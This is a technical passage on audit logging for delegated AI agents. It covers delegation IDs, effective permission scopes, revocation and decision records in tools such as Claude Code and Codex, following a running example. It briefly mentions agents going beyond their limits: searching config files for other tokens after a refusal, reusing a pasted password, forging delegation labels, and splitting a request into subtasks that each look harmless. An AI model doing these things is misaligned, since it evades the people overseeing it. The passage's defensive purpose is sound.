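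These queries depend on the parent links, which the paper's event format treats as optional. If the link from d-2 to d-1 is missing, the query for d-1 returns one harmless entry and omits the other four without warning. Ana's company should require the field whenever an agent starts another. The paper also allows the child to inherit its parent's identifier, so that c-12 would act under d-1. That removes the risk of a lost link, but the log then has no separate record of the narrower authority that the parent passed on.

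The paper's theory also allows a delegation to descend from several others, but its event format has only one parent field. If p-7 started one child to serve both of Ana's requests, the log would have to omit one request or record it another way.

The explicit "unknown" in step 4 distinguishes an action that nobody delegated from one whose delegation wasn't recorded. If Ana opens a ticket by hand, the entry correctly has no delegation. But if a faulty connector drops the identifier from a child's call, a blank field would make the call look like Ana's own. In the schema of AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, a missing `subagentRunId` instead means that the parent agent produced the event. This keeps messages short and is reasonable for drawing a chat window, but in an audit log, any bug that lost the field would attribute the child's action to the parent.

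#### Watching for actions of a new kind

Delegation identifiers also let a reviewer see how the work under one grant changes over time. Mishra and Sharad imagine a user who asks an agent to summarize fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay and then posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. If the four log entries share a delegation identifier, the reviewer can read them together and see the task widening.

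They suggest an automatic check for this. It collects the combinations of tool type, verb, resource type and sensitivity label seen early in a delegation and its descendants. It then flags a significant new combination, such as a first write or share, unless the log also contains an approval that widened the delegation.

In Ana's case, the approval would explain the database read. The check might still flag the ticket as the child's first write, even if d-2 had allowed tickets from the start, because it compares each action with the child's earlier ones, not with the terms of the grant. A flag also wouldn't show whether the child had misread its task, followed a malicious instruction in the logs or taken a sensible next step. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge this and present the check as a way to choose what to review.

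### Why a session number or a text label falls short

The session number that most runtimes already write is an unreliable delegation identifier because it can split one delegation or merge several. If c-12 ran in a separate runtime, it would have its own session, and a retry after a crash might add another, with no record that all of them served the same request. The parent's session, however, would cover both of Ana's requests. Like a bare run number, a session number also has no link to a parent.

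Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the web publishing system's AI tools, describes a related problem. Drupal's modules attach text tags to their AI calls, and the tag for the agent's thread is identical on calls by a parent and its sub-agent, so it groups their calls without showing which agent made each one. Each program that reads the tags has to interpret their prefixes for itself, because the prefixes follow an undocumented convention that nobody maintains. A recent change had added a prefix that no existing program read.

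Another shortcut is to add a text field called `delegation_id` and let the agents fill it in. Tracing tools can already pass such values between services in a header called Baggage. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes to carry two identifiers this way, one for the user who delegated authority and one for the agent. From these, a service could tell that log-investigator was acting for Ana, but not which of her requests it was acting on.

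The larger weakness, as with the trace header, is that nothing stops a program from entering a false value. A compromised agent could label its actions with a harmless delegation, perhaps one belonging to another employee. The identifiers in the Kubernetes proposal are meant for access decisions as well as logs, so unless something verifies them, a false value could lead to a wrong access decision as well as mislead an auditor.

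In Mishra and Sharad's design, only the gateway may issue delegation identifiers, and it ties each one to an authenticated person, a time and a session. It treats anything the agent adds as an unverified hint. The log also raises an alarm if one delegation identifier appears with two different people's names.

That alarm would catch c-12 using a delegation that belonged to one of Ana's colleagues, but not c-12 using d-1 in place of d-2, since Ana's name is correct for both. To prevent the second case, the gateway must also identify which run is calling and which delegation that run holds. The paper lists the observed agent instance among the facts that the gateway establishes, but its event format makes that field optional.

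A person can also keep each delegation small. In one of the paper's examples, an insider who wants to leak ten documents issues ten delegations that each read one document, and an eleventh to share the result. None of them looks alarming alone. But every entry also includes the principal's name, so an investigator can search for all external shares by that person. An unusual number of short delegations may itself be a warning sign.

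### How much do existing methods miss?

Mishra and Sharad tested how well an analyst could recover delegations without the new field. They generated synthetic activity for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 20 to 500 events per delegation. Between 10% and 40% of users had overlapping delegations, and 60% to 80% of events had trace identifiers. They ran each of three workflows 3,000 times. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results. In the second, agents start other agents and pass on authority. The third consists of repeated attempts, with failures and changes of approach.

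They compared three ways to group the events:

- *Trace only* uses the trace identifier, or a session or task number if there is none.
- *Time window* groups events that occur close together. The authors tried 5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes, and reported whichever did best for each workflow.
- *Hybrid* combines traces and sessions with time, user, agent and tool. The paper describes this as close to what security teams do now.

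*Recall* is the share of a delegation's events that a method puts in the right group. The table gives the median, with the 5th percentile in brackets to show how badly the method does on its worst cases. *Ambiguity*, also given as a median, is meant to count the groupings that fit the log, so 1 is ideal.

| Measure and workflow | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, parallel reads | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
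| Recall, multi-agent | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Recall, retries | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |
| Ambiguity, parallel reads | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Ambiguity, multi-agent | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Ambiguity, retries | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives 10,856 as the trace-only figure and 0.79 as the hybrid's, but the tables list both under the time window. This error makes current practice look unreliable on recall, although in the tables the hybrid has full recall in every workflow, even at the 5th percentile.

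The hybrid's full recall doesn't show that it kept unrelated events apart, because recall counts only the events that a method misses. A method that put everyone's work into one group would also score 1. The paper doesn't report how many unrelated events each group contained, but the hybrid's high ambiguity suggests that its groups included some.

The ambiguity scores are hard to interpret, though. If ambiguity counted the groupings that fit the log, all three methods should have had the same score, because they worked from the same logs. The scores must therefore depend partly on the method. In the parallel-reads workflow, the trace-only method had the ideal score of 1 but found 6% of a typical delegation's events, so a method can produce a single answer that is badly wrong.

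The gateway method's score of 1 on both measures was guaranteed for every event the gateway covers, because the gateway writes the delegation on each event and the researchers took the correct answers from the gateway's own records. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge this. The synthetic setup routed 80% of tool calls through the gateway, so recall over all calls would probably be nearer 0.8. The experiment does measure how far the older methods fall short under conditions chosen to stress them.

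In the multi-agent workflow, the one most like Ana's, all three older methods had a median recall of 1 because each delegation produced one connected trace. In the other workflows, a typical delegation spanned 35 or 55 separate pieces. Mishra and Sharad fairly call the match a coincidence of the setup, but some products create it deliberately by nesting a child's spans under its parent's. Where the nesting holds, an investigator can probably recover all of Ana's job from its trace, but they still can't tell from the trace which actions fell under d-1 and which under d-2.

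The extra fields seem to add little storage or delay. In a separate test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the average entry grew by 247 bytes, from 341 to 588. For a company whose agents make a million tool calls a day, that would add about 90 gigabytes a year before compression. The gateway added 0.29 milliseconds per call at the 95th percentile, and the researchers expect higher overhead at production scale. Queries were easier to write but ran no faster. They took one to three steps, compared with five to fourteen for the older methods, by the researchers' own count.

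### What OpenTelemetry and OCSF record today

Whether the proof's premise about standard telemetry holds depends on what the standards contain. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source standard for traces, metrics and logs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for the operations in an agent's work: `create_agent` for creating an agent, `invoke_agent` for calling one, and `execute_tool` for calling a tool. An agent's span can include the agent's identifier, name, description and version, along with a conversation identifier.

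In Ana's job, the child's work would appear as an `invoke_agent` span, with `execute_tool` spans for the database reads and the ticket. The agent identifier would probably be log-investigator's, not c-12's, because the conventions' example identifies a stored OpenAI assistant. None of the attributes identifies a parent agent, a delegation or an authorization. According to a TinyFish commentary, the conventions identify the software that ran but not the delegation that started it.

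The conventions change quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the AI additions in versions 1.37 to 1.41, which include names for MCP calls, workflows and reasoning tokens but no delegation field. A proposed change to OpenTelemetry would record whether an agent was started by another agent or called directly. Direct calls include those from scheduled jobs as well as people. This would show that c-12 was a sub-agent, but not which agent started it or which grant it acted under.

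In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release by August 21 and that the conventions still had "Development" status, which means the names they define may change.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format that lets tools from different companies read one another's security logs. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for AI operations. According to documentation from Tenzir, which makes software for processing security data, one part of this addition describes the model and the other, `message_context`, describes the exchange.

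lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)* reproduces a development version of 1.9.0. In that version, `message_context` has fields for the AI's role, the application, the service, a session or conversation identifier and token counts, as lmodel shows. One of the roles is for a component that coordinates several agents, which would describe p-7 but not link it to c-12. The format's `actor` object, which describes who or what performed an action, has places for a user, a session and authorizations, but none for a delegation or its parent. OCSF does have an object called `agent`, but it means a security sensor on a computer, so anyone who recorded c-12 there would be filing it as monitoring software.

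Snowflake, a commercial data platform, already records part of the chain. Its *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026) describes a new column in the access log that lists the agents behind each access in order, from the one nearest the access to the one at the top. If Ana's payment database were on Snowflake and the agents were Snowflake's own, the entry could show the child and then the parent. For an outside agent such as hers, the log gives only the type "external agent", with no identifier or name. The column also leaves out the grants the agents acted under, so two requests from Ana to the same pair of agents would produce the same list.

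Ana's company can already add a delegation identifier to OpenTelemetry spans as a custom attribute. Mishra and Sharad count this as partial support, because the standard can carry the value but doesn't define who may issue it, how it relates to a parent delegation or what its absence means. The company would have to write those rules itself and get each service that logs the child's actions to follow them.

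## Recording the permissions the child really had

The identifier d-2 on a log entry shows which grant covered an action, but not what the child could do under that grant. Suppose Ana's child, c-12, tries to read the database at 14:36 and the runtime refuses. At 15:39 the child makes the same request under the same grant, and the runtime allows it. A reader can explain the difference only if the log records the child's *effective scope*, the permissions it can use at a given moment once every limit is applied.

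Three limits apply. The parent can't pass on a permission it doesn't hold, the child gets only what the parent grants, and company policy may withhold some permissions from children or attach conditions to them. The effective scope is the intersection of the three, meaning the permissions that appear in all of them:

```
E(t) = H(t) ∩ G ∩ P(t)
```

H(t) is what the parent holds at time t, G is what it granted, and P(t) is what policy permits at time t. Suppose version 14 of the company's policy lets children use `repo.read`, `logs.read` and `ticket.create`, and lets them use `db.read` only after a person approves. For c-12 the sets are:

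| Permission | p-7 holds it | d-2 grants it | Policy 14 permits it | c-12 has it at the start | c-12 has it after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `repo.read` | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| `repo.write` | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| `logs.read` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `db.read` | Yes | Yes | After approval | No | Yes |
| `ticket.create` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

c-12 starts with `logs.read` and `ticket.create`, and gains `db.read` on approval. It never has `repo.read` because d-2 leaves it out, even though its parent holds that permission and the policy permits it.

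If c-12 starts a child of its own, that child's H(t) is c-12's effective scope. For an agent k levels below p-7, the formula becomes:

```
E_k(t) = E_0(t) ∩ G_1 ∩ P_1(t) ∩ G_2 ∩ P_2(t) ∩ … ∩ G_k ∩ P_k(t)
```

E_0(t) is p-7's own scope, and each level down intersects it with one more grant and one more policy limit. An intersection is never larger than any of its parts, so at any given moment a child can't have a permission its parent lacks. In *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules while agents run, Besanson (2026) derives the same property and requires every trace entry to hold the intersected authority at the time of execution. A scope can still grow over time, as c-12's does at the approval.

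The sets also have to be comparable. If a parent holds `repo.write` and grants `repo.read`, matching by name gives an empty result, although in many systems anyone who can write can also read. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, also compute an agent's permissions as an intersection, but they leave it to each domain to define which scopes are narrower than others. A company has to define this ordering before anyone can interpret the scopes in its logs.

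### Why the requested or granted scope misleads

Logging only the grant would mislead a reviewer, although it is easier because the runtime already has the grant when the child starts. d-2 includes `db.read` from the beginning, so the reviewer would conclude that c-12 could read the database at 14:36. The refusal would then look like a fault in the runtime, and the approval would look unnecessary. The requested scope is even less reliable, because the parent's model writes the request and can include any permission in it.

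A log of the parent's request can also understate what the child could do. ZeroClaw has code for giving a spawned child fewer permissions than its parent, but according to its June 2026 documentation, both places in the code that start children pass on the parent's full set. If a parent told its child to read only the logs, the child would still have all of the parent's permissions.

Limits can also be lost between the policy and the service that enforces it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The structured policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential for sending mail without those limits. The mail service can validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Besanson describes a related failure in which a tool uses the sub-agent's own credentials,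 which are broader than the authority of the chain that called it.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports a case from a production platform. When the software failed to tie a user's session to a workspace, it silently fell back to a wider, global login. A related interface reported success even when the tie had failed. There was no attacker, and the engineers fixed both bugs in the ordinary way. But a log that recorded the intended workspace would have been wrong for every request after the failure.

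The component that checks the call should therefore record the scope it used. If the runtime enforces the limit but calls the ticket service with Ana's own broad token, the entry should record that too. In that case, the runtime allows only `ticket.create`, but the token would also let c-12 close tickets if it bypassed the runtime.

### Three ways to record it

The most direct method is to copy the full effective scope into every record. When c-12 starts, its scope is `["logs.read","ticket.create"]`, which takes 29 bytes. Real scopes are longer because they contain directories, permitted commands, spending limits and expiry times. With the full scope in each record, a reviewer can interpret any entry on its own. Tallam asks for roughly this, a trace that a reviewer can judge without rerunning the workflow or querying the live permission system. However, the copies also show anyone who can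 read the log which directories and systems the agents can reach.

A shorter method is to record a policy version and a scope identifier:

```
policy_version:  14
scope_id:        s-3
```

A separate table stores each distinct scope once, under an ID such as s-3, which stands for `logs.read` and `ticket.create`. The policy version alone doesn't identify the child's permissions, because version 14 was in force both when the runtime refused the database read and when it allowed it.

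This method fails if someone deletes version 14, or edits it without changing the number. If the table still has s-3, a reviewer can tell what c-12 could do but not why. If the log had only the policy version, the reviewer couldn't tell either. A hash of the policy text could confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but it can't restore a lost one. The company has to keep old policies and scope tables for as long as it keeps the logs that cite them. It also has to keep any group lists the policies depend on, because the effect of a rule for "the payments team" could change when the team's membership does, without any edit to the policy.

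The remaining method is to record only the changes. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, the September version of their internet draft, propose an *authorization transition record* for this. It has the previous state, the new state, the event that triggered the change and the actor responsible. The draft lists initial grants, approvals, narrowing, revocation and expiry as changes to record. For Ana's job, the approval might produce this:

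```json
{
  "event_id": "auth-3",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-03T15:38:20Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "run": "c-12",
  "delegation": "d-2",
  "previous_state": { "scope": ["logs.read", "ticket.create"] },
  "new_state": { "scope": ["logs.read", "ticket.create", "db.read"] },
  "trigger": { "type": "user_approval" },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "u-88" }
}
```

A reviewer finds the scope at 14:36 by starting from c-12's first record and applying each later change up to that time. The result is `logs.read` and `ticket.create`, so the refusal was correct. The same procedure shows that the scope at 15:39 included `db.read`.

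The `run` and `delegation` fields above are additions. The draft's own example identifies the user who approved the change but not the agent whose permissions changed, which is a serious omission when a parent and several children share a trace. In another of the draft's examples, from the same trace, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 with `calendar.write`, but the transition record adds `calendar.write` at 10:02. The draft describes its examples as illustrative, so they probably weren't meant as one timeline. But a reviewer who found these records in a real log couldn't tell whether the agent had acted two minutes before it had permission or whether the 10:02 record concerned a different agent.

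Missing records can also make replay wrong. Each record includes the previous state, so a lost change usually shows up as a mismatch between the records on either side of it, unless the lost changes cancel out. If the log loses both the approval that added `db.read` and the expiry that removed it, the remaining records still match, and a database read made between the approval and the expiry looks unauthorized.

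Some permission changes have no obvious moment to record. Nobody acts when a permission expires, so the recorded state must include an expiry time that the replay can apply. If the company publishes policy version 15 without `ticket.create`, the scope of every running child changes at once. Either the runtime must then write a record for each child, or the replay must combine each child's history with the policy's history.

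For a rough comparison of cost, assume a million tool calls a day from 50,000 runs, 2,000 bytes for a realistic scope, 40 bytes for the two identifiers, and three changes per run at 400 bytes each:

| Method | Storage per year, before compression | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy on each record | 730 GB | The runtime copies the grant instead of the scope it checked |
| Policy version and scope identifier | 15 GB, plus the stored policies and scopes | Someone deletes or edits what the identifiers refer to |
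| Replayable changes | 22 GB | A change is missing, out of order or not tied to a run |

The two methods that use less storage work well together, because a reviewer can compare the scope identifier on each action with the permissions obtained by replaying the logged changes. A mismatch means that a record is missing or that the runtime checked the call against the wrong scope. Under these assumptions, the two methods together need about 37 GB a year, a twentieth of what full copies need.

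### ZeroClaw's check that a child gains nothing

A runtime can also confirm, before a child starts, that its scope is no wider than its parent's. ZeroClaw has a function for this called `ensure_no_escalation_beyond`. When code supplies a custom policy for a child, the function compares it with the parent's field by field. The fields include:

- the agent's level of autonomy;
- the directories it may read and write;
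- the commands it may run, and for how long;
- the environment variables that its shell commands receive;
- the limits on actions per hour and cost per day;
- whether the runtime blocks high-risk commands and requires approval for medium-risk ones.

ZeroClaw refuses to start a child if any field of its permissions is wider than the parent's, and it names that field in the error. Every command the child is permitted to run must also be on the parent's list. For forbidden paths, every entry on the parent's list must also be on the child's, since a shorter list of prohibitions gives more freedom.

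An error that names the field is much more useful to an auditor than "spawn failed", because it shows which limit the child would have exceeded. But ZeroClaw returns the error to the parent agent as the result of its tool call, so unless the runtime also logs it, the error may be recorded only in the conversation. A successful check shows only that the child had no more permissions than its parent in the fields compared, so the log would need the child's scope as well as the result. In the June 2026 version, this comparison doesn't run for spawned children, because neither spawn site supplies a custom policy and each child inherits its parent's.

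### Credentials that can only be narrowed

ZeroClaw's check happens inside the runtime, so an auditor has to trust the runtime. Some credentials have the narrowing built in. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but from which no holder can remove them. It relies on HMAC, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. For Ana's ticket it might work like this:

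1. The ticket service has a secret key K. It picks a random number and computes s0 = HMAC(K, number). The number and s0 form the parent's token.
2. The runtime adds a caveat for the child, using s0 as the key: s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = create").
3. It adds another in the same way: s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 16:30").
4. The child receives the random number, the two caveats and s2, but not s0 or s1.
5. When the child presents the token, the service starts from K, recomputes the chain, compares the result with s2 and checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

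The child could use s2 to add another caveat for a child of its own. To remove "operation = create", it would need s0, which it can't compute from s2. The parent can make the narrower token without contacting the ticket service.

Macaroons can also express the condition on `db.read` with a *third-party caveat*, which requires fresh proof from another service, such as an approval service. The database token could have that caveat from the start, and c-12 couldn't use the token until a person had approved and the approval service had issued the proof.

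Only the service with K can verify a macaroon, so an outside auditor would have to trust the service's result or obtain K, which would also let the auditor forge tokens. Biscuit, a similar token, uses public-key signatures instead. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* page shows that developers were still working on it in late November 2026. According to Biscuit's documentation, a holder can narrow a token's permissions without contacting anyone, and a service can verify the token with public information alone. An auditor with the issuer's public key could therefore verify it too.

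The narrowing still depends on how the service interprets the token. ArdurAI's *adr 017 biscuit attenuation narrowing semantics*, a design note from a small project, describes a verifier that let holders silently widen their permissions by appending a block to a Biscuit token. The fix was to compare each block with its parent and reject any that granted wider permissions. The signatures did not prevent the problem, because holders were allowed to append blocks and the verifier misinterpreted them.

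A verified token shows an auditor that the issuer granted the original authority and that every later holder kept the restrictions already on it. It also shows the most that c-12 could have done with that token. It doesn't show that company policy permitted the action at that moment, or that c-12 had no other token, such as Ana's. A macaroon also doesn't identify who added each caveat. The log should therefore include the token's identifier, its caveats and the effective scope. It shouldn't contain a live token, because anyone who read the log could use that token.

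A token also can't show whether someone has revoked it. Biscuit's documentation says that revocation needs state kept outside the token, and macaroons need either such state or short lifetimes and fresh proofs.

### Revocation during a run

Suppose Ana withdraws d-2 at 15:41, and the ticket appears at 15:42. In the formula, G becomes empty at 15:41, and so do the effective scopes of the child and any child below it. Whether the child actually stops depends on when the software next checks its permissions. Tallam distinguishes checks at the start of a workflow, at each access and before the results go back to the user. With a check only at the start, c-12 would continue despite the withdrawal.

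Expiry times are a weak way to enforce the withdrawal of a permission when agents work quickly. If a token lasts five minutes and an agent makes two calls a second, it could make up to 600 calls after the withdrawal. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin that proposes limiting the number of calls between checks instead. With a limit of ten, the agent could make at most ten calls after the withdrawal, regardless of its speed. An audit record can support either method if it includes the time of the last check and the number of calls since.

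Even a timely check can miss work that has already left the agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the local process has exited. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message, and a worker there later acts on it. Ana's ticket could appear at 15:42 this way. Zhu and Wang add a *fence* at each service, a barrier that stops the service from accepting anything more under the old grant. In their small test suite, a late action still got through in the runs with only a cancellation or only a stop on new grants, but not in the runs that added a fence.

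A useful revocation record therefore includes at least the time Ana withdrew the grant and the time each service began to refuse it. If the ticket service set its fence at 15:43, the ticket was late but explicable, whereas a fence set at 15:41 would mean the service failed to enforce it. Zhu and Wang also allow the status "indeterminate" for when a service can't confirm either "stopped" or "still running". Recording a timeout as "stopped" would be fabricating evidence. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point that withdrawing the grant after a request times out prevents a retry but doesn't reveal whether the first attempt succeeded. Revocation also can't recall information the child has already sent.

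It is harder to work out who loses authority when agents share a child. Suppose Ana's parent agent and a colleague's both delegate `logs.read` to the same log-investigator, and Ana withdraws her delegation. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the delegations as a graph, with each delegation as a link. An agent keeps its authority if at least one unbroken path still leads to it from a trusted starting point. The agents that lose authority when link e goes are:

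```
T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

These are the agents reachable before the withdrawal but not after it. Here G means the graph, not the grant as in the earlier formula. The shared log-investigator keeps `logs.read` through the colleague. A system that revoked everything below Ana's link would stop work the colleague had authorized. A system that searched only inside its own company could miss a child running elsewhere.

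Several withdrawals have to be evaluated together. If Ana and her colleague both withdraw, removing either link alone has no effect, because the other path remains. A system that processed each withdrawal separately against the original graph would therefore revoke nothing, even though the child has lost both paths.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on agent workflows built with LangGraph, a common toolkit, and found shared children in 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input. Their 500 traces come from running each combination 20 times, so the repeats add little evidence about how common sharing is. Their signed revocation log records when each link was withdrawn, so a reviewer can rebuild the graph for any moment. The rebuilt graph accounts only for withdrawals that have reached the reviewer's copy of the log, and the paper leaves their delivery to other systems.

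When the log-investigator, a shared child, continues under the colleague's delegation, Ana's company should also log the transition from d-2 to the colleague's grant. Zhu and Wang require an explicit switch of this kind so that work started under the old authority can't continue unnoticed under the new one.

### Permissions that can't be listed

The scopes so far have been short lists of named operations, but a shell runs any command the agent types. A permission called `shell.run` could therefore cover reading a file, deleting a directory or connecting to a database. If c-12 had a shell with network access, it could start a database client, log in with the password that Ana pasted into her prompt, and read the database even though its logged scope didn't include `db.read`.

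Ibrahim and Li conclude that listing every operation an agent might perform is infeasible, and that limiting the resources it can reach is more practical. For a shell, the log can record the boundary around it:

```
scope_kind:     boundary
account:        agent-runner
read_paths:     /srv/payments/logs
write_paths:    /tmp/c-12
network:        tickets.example.com
credentials:    ticket-token-7
```

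This is an upper limit on what the child could do. A reviewer can use it to check whether an action was possible within that limit, but the log can't show whether anyone specifically permitted the action. The credentials line matters because the child could do anything the token allowed. Here the restriction in the network line would have prevented the direct database login if the operating system or a sandbox enforced it.

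A browser session is harder to bound. If the child uses Ana's logged-in browser, its scope is everything her accounts can do on every site it can open, and those sites can change their features without notice. The record can include the permitted sites and the logged-in accounts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that each enforcement point has access to different information. A sandbox can restrict files and network connections but can't interpret an action inside an application, while the application can often identify only whose credential it received. For a browser or a shell, the log should therefore record which component enforced the boundary.

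### Steps that are harmful only in combination

A correct effective scope can still permit a harmful sequence of actions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, where no rule forbids either step alone. Ana's child could similarly use its two starting permissions to read a customer's email address in the payment logs and copy it into a ticket on another firm's system. Every log entry would show a call within the child's scope.

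Dividing the work among children can hide the sequence further. If one child read the logs and another opened the ticket, neither child's scope would contain both permissions. Tallam cites an attack that splits a request into subtasks that look harmless but together break a security policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios.

A policy can make a permission depend on what has already happened. For example, `ticket.create` could require approval once any agent under d-1 has read customer data. P(t) then depends on the job's history as well as the time, so the log needs to record the event that changed the permission. That record could be a label such as `customer_data_read`, with the time and the run that caused it, and it needn't include the data itself.

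Shared limits need similar treatment. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which gives two children permission to buy one each. Each child stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared count from which an agent reserves an item before buying it, with the check and the reservation done in a single step. A full transition record for every purchase would be wasteful, so the scope can hold the limit and each action's entry can hold the amount that remained when the runtime checked.

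## Recording who or what allowed or refused each action

The child's effective scope explains why its first database read failed and its second succeeded, but not who or what made the difference. For that the log needs a *decision record*, an entry that gives the outcome of one permission check and identifies the person, rule or program behind it. It should hold at least:

- the call, the run that made it and the delegation it came under;
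- the outcome;
- the decider, which may be a rule, a script, a classifier (here, a model that judges whether an action is safe) or a person;
- the rule and its policy version, or the person's account;
- any condition on the decision, such as an expiry time.

Conditions can include changes to the call itself. Anthropic notes that a permission decision in Claude Code can rewrite a tool's input, so the call that runs may differ from the one the model requested.

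### Ana's refusal and approval

For the refused database read, the record might be:

```
decision_id:     dec-1
time:            2026-12-03T14:36:05Z
run:             c-12
delegation:      d-2
call:            call-44
action:          db.read
outcome:         refused
decider:         rule
rule:            child-db-read
policy_version:  14
reason_code:     approval_required
```

An hour later Ana, whose account is u-88, approves the read:

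```
decision_id:     dec-2
time:            2026-12-03T15:38:20Z
answers:         dec-1
run:             c-12
delegation:      d-2
action:          db.read
outcome:         allowed
decider:         person
person:          u-88
condition:       one call, before 16:38:20Z
scope_change:    auth-3
```

The `answers` field connects the approval to the refusal, so a reviewer who finds either record can find the other. The `run` field limits the approval to c-12, since p-7 may have other children that also request access to the database. The `person` field is separate from the principal even though both are Ana here. If company policy requires the database's owner to approve reads, a reviewer can compare the two fields and see that the person who asked for the work also approved it. The `scope_change` field points to the record of the new permission.

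When the child tries again, its model issues a call with a new number, say call-52. The runtime should write a short third record for that call, with dec-2 as the basis for allowing it. Otherwise the log has an approval and a database read, and the reviewer has to assume that the approval covered the read.

Codex has a similar override. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. If the reviewer denies a request, the user can pick the denial from a list and approve the action. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, not similar ones. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again, so a person's approval isn't always the final decision on a call.

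Ana's records make it hard to check whether the child took "that exact action". It could get approval to read failed payments and then read the whole customer table, and both would appear as `db.read`. Recording a fingerprint of the approved query on dec-1 and of the executed query on the record for call-52 would show whether the queries matched, without storing either one.

### Refusals, and calls that nobody reviewed

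A refused call leaves no result entry, so the decision record is the only sign of it outside the transcript. Refusals can be the most informative entries in a log. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own use, including an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. If a runtime blocks each step of such a search, only the refusals reveal it. In Ana's case, a reviewer would want to know whether c-12 tried the password in its prompt after its call was refused.

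Logged refusals also explain why some runs stop. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to allow actions instead of a person, the agent stops and asks for a human after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. If no human is available, the process ends. Codex interrupts the turn after three consecutive denials, or ten among the last fifty reviews.

Most calls never reach a reviewer. In what OpenAI calls an illustrative snapshot of its internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. If only reviewed actions produced decision records, 93% of the actions would have none, and a missing record could mean that the sandbox allowed the call or that the log lost an entry. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in their measure of how much of a run a log covers, which can't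 distinguish a step that never happened from one that wasn't recorded. They suggest explicit markers. For permission checks, the marker can be a brief record that names the sandbox settings as the decider. The software library ai-tool-guard already takes this approach. According to its *Decision Records*, every check of a tool call produces a record with the rules that matched and a readable reason, whether the outcome is allow, deny or "require approval".

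### What Claude Code's `tool_decision` event blurs

Claude Code's `tool_decision` event records an outcome, "accept" or "reject", and a source, which has six possible values. The meaning of some source values depends on whether a person is using Claude Code in the terminal or a program is running it through the Agent SDK or in non-interactive mode.

| Source | In an interactive session | Through the SDK or non-interactively |
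|---|---|---|
| `config` | Claude Code decided without asking, or the request for permission failed | The same |
| `hook` | A hook returned the decision | The same |
| `user_permanent` | A person chose "don't ask again" | That choice, or a later call that matched the saved rule |
| `user_temporary` | A person approved once, or for the session | That choice, or a later call that it covered |
| `user_abort` | A person dismissed the prompt | The same, or someone interrupted the turn while a request was pending |
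| `user_reject` | A person chose "No" | That choice, or a call that matched a personal deny rule |

Suppose Ana decides once to let an agent edit files for the rest of a session, and it makes 50 edits. In the terminal, the log would show one `user_temporary` event and 49 `config` events, with nothing in the 49 to link them to Ana. Through the SDK, it would show 50 `user_temporary` events, as though she had approved each edit separately.

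The `config` value covers at least nine origins: project settings, personal rules, the company's managed policy, command-line flags, the permission mode, the classifier, an earlier grant for the session, a tool that Claude Code treats as inherently safe, and a failed request for permission. A separate field identifies the classifier's decisions. For the others, Anthropic states that no attribute identifies the rule or setting behind a refusal. A refusal that enforces the security team's managed policy can look identical to one caused by a fault, such as a closed input stream.

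According to Anthropic, Claude Code reported failed permission requests as `user_reject` before version 2.1.216. A log from an earlier version may show Ana refusing calls she never saw, so a reviewer needs to know which version wrote the log to interpret the value.

If Ana's company set up its own MCP server for the payment database, the log entry for the refused read would be even vaguer. The event gives the name of any tool on such a server as `mcp_tool` unless an administrator turns on detailed logging, so the entry would amount to "some MCP tool, reject, config". From version 2.1.310, it would also include the child's `agent_id`, which earlier versions put only on trace spans. But if the company lowers the limit on attributes per event, the parent's identifier is dropped first, then the child's.

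For a few versions, Claude Code also sent a `safety_event` that came much closer to a full decision record. It could identify the settings source behind a rule (`policySettings` for managed policy, `userSettings` for the developer's own) and included a reason code such as `mode:dontAsk`. For some approvals, it recorded whether the approval covered one call or a whole session. Its own fields held no command text, file paths or host names, so a log can evidently identify a rule's source without storing content. Claude Code stopped sending the event in version 2.1.312, and no setting restores it.

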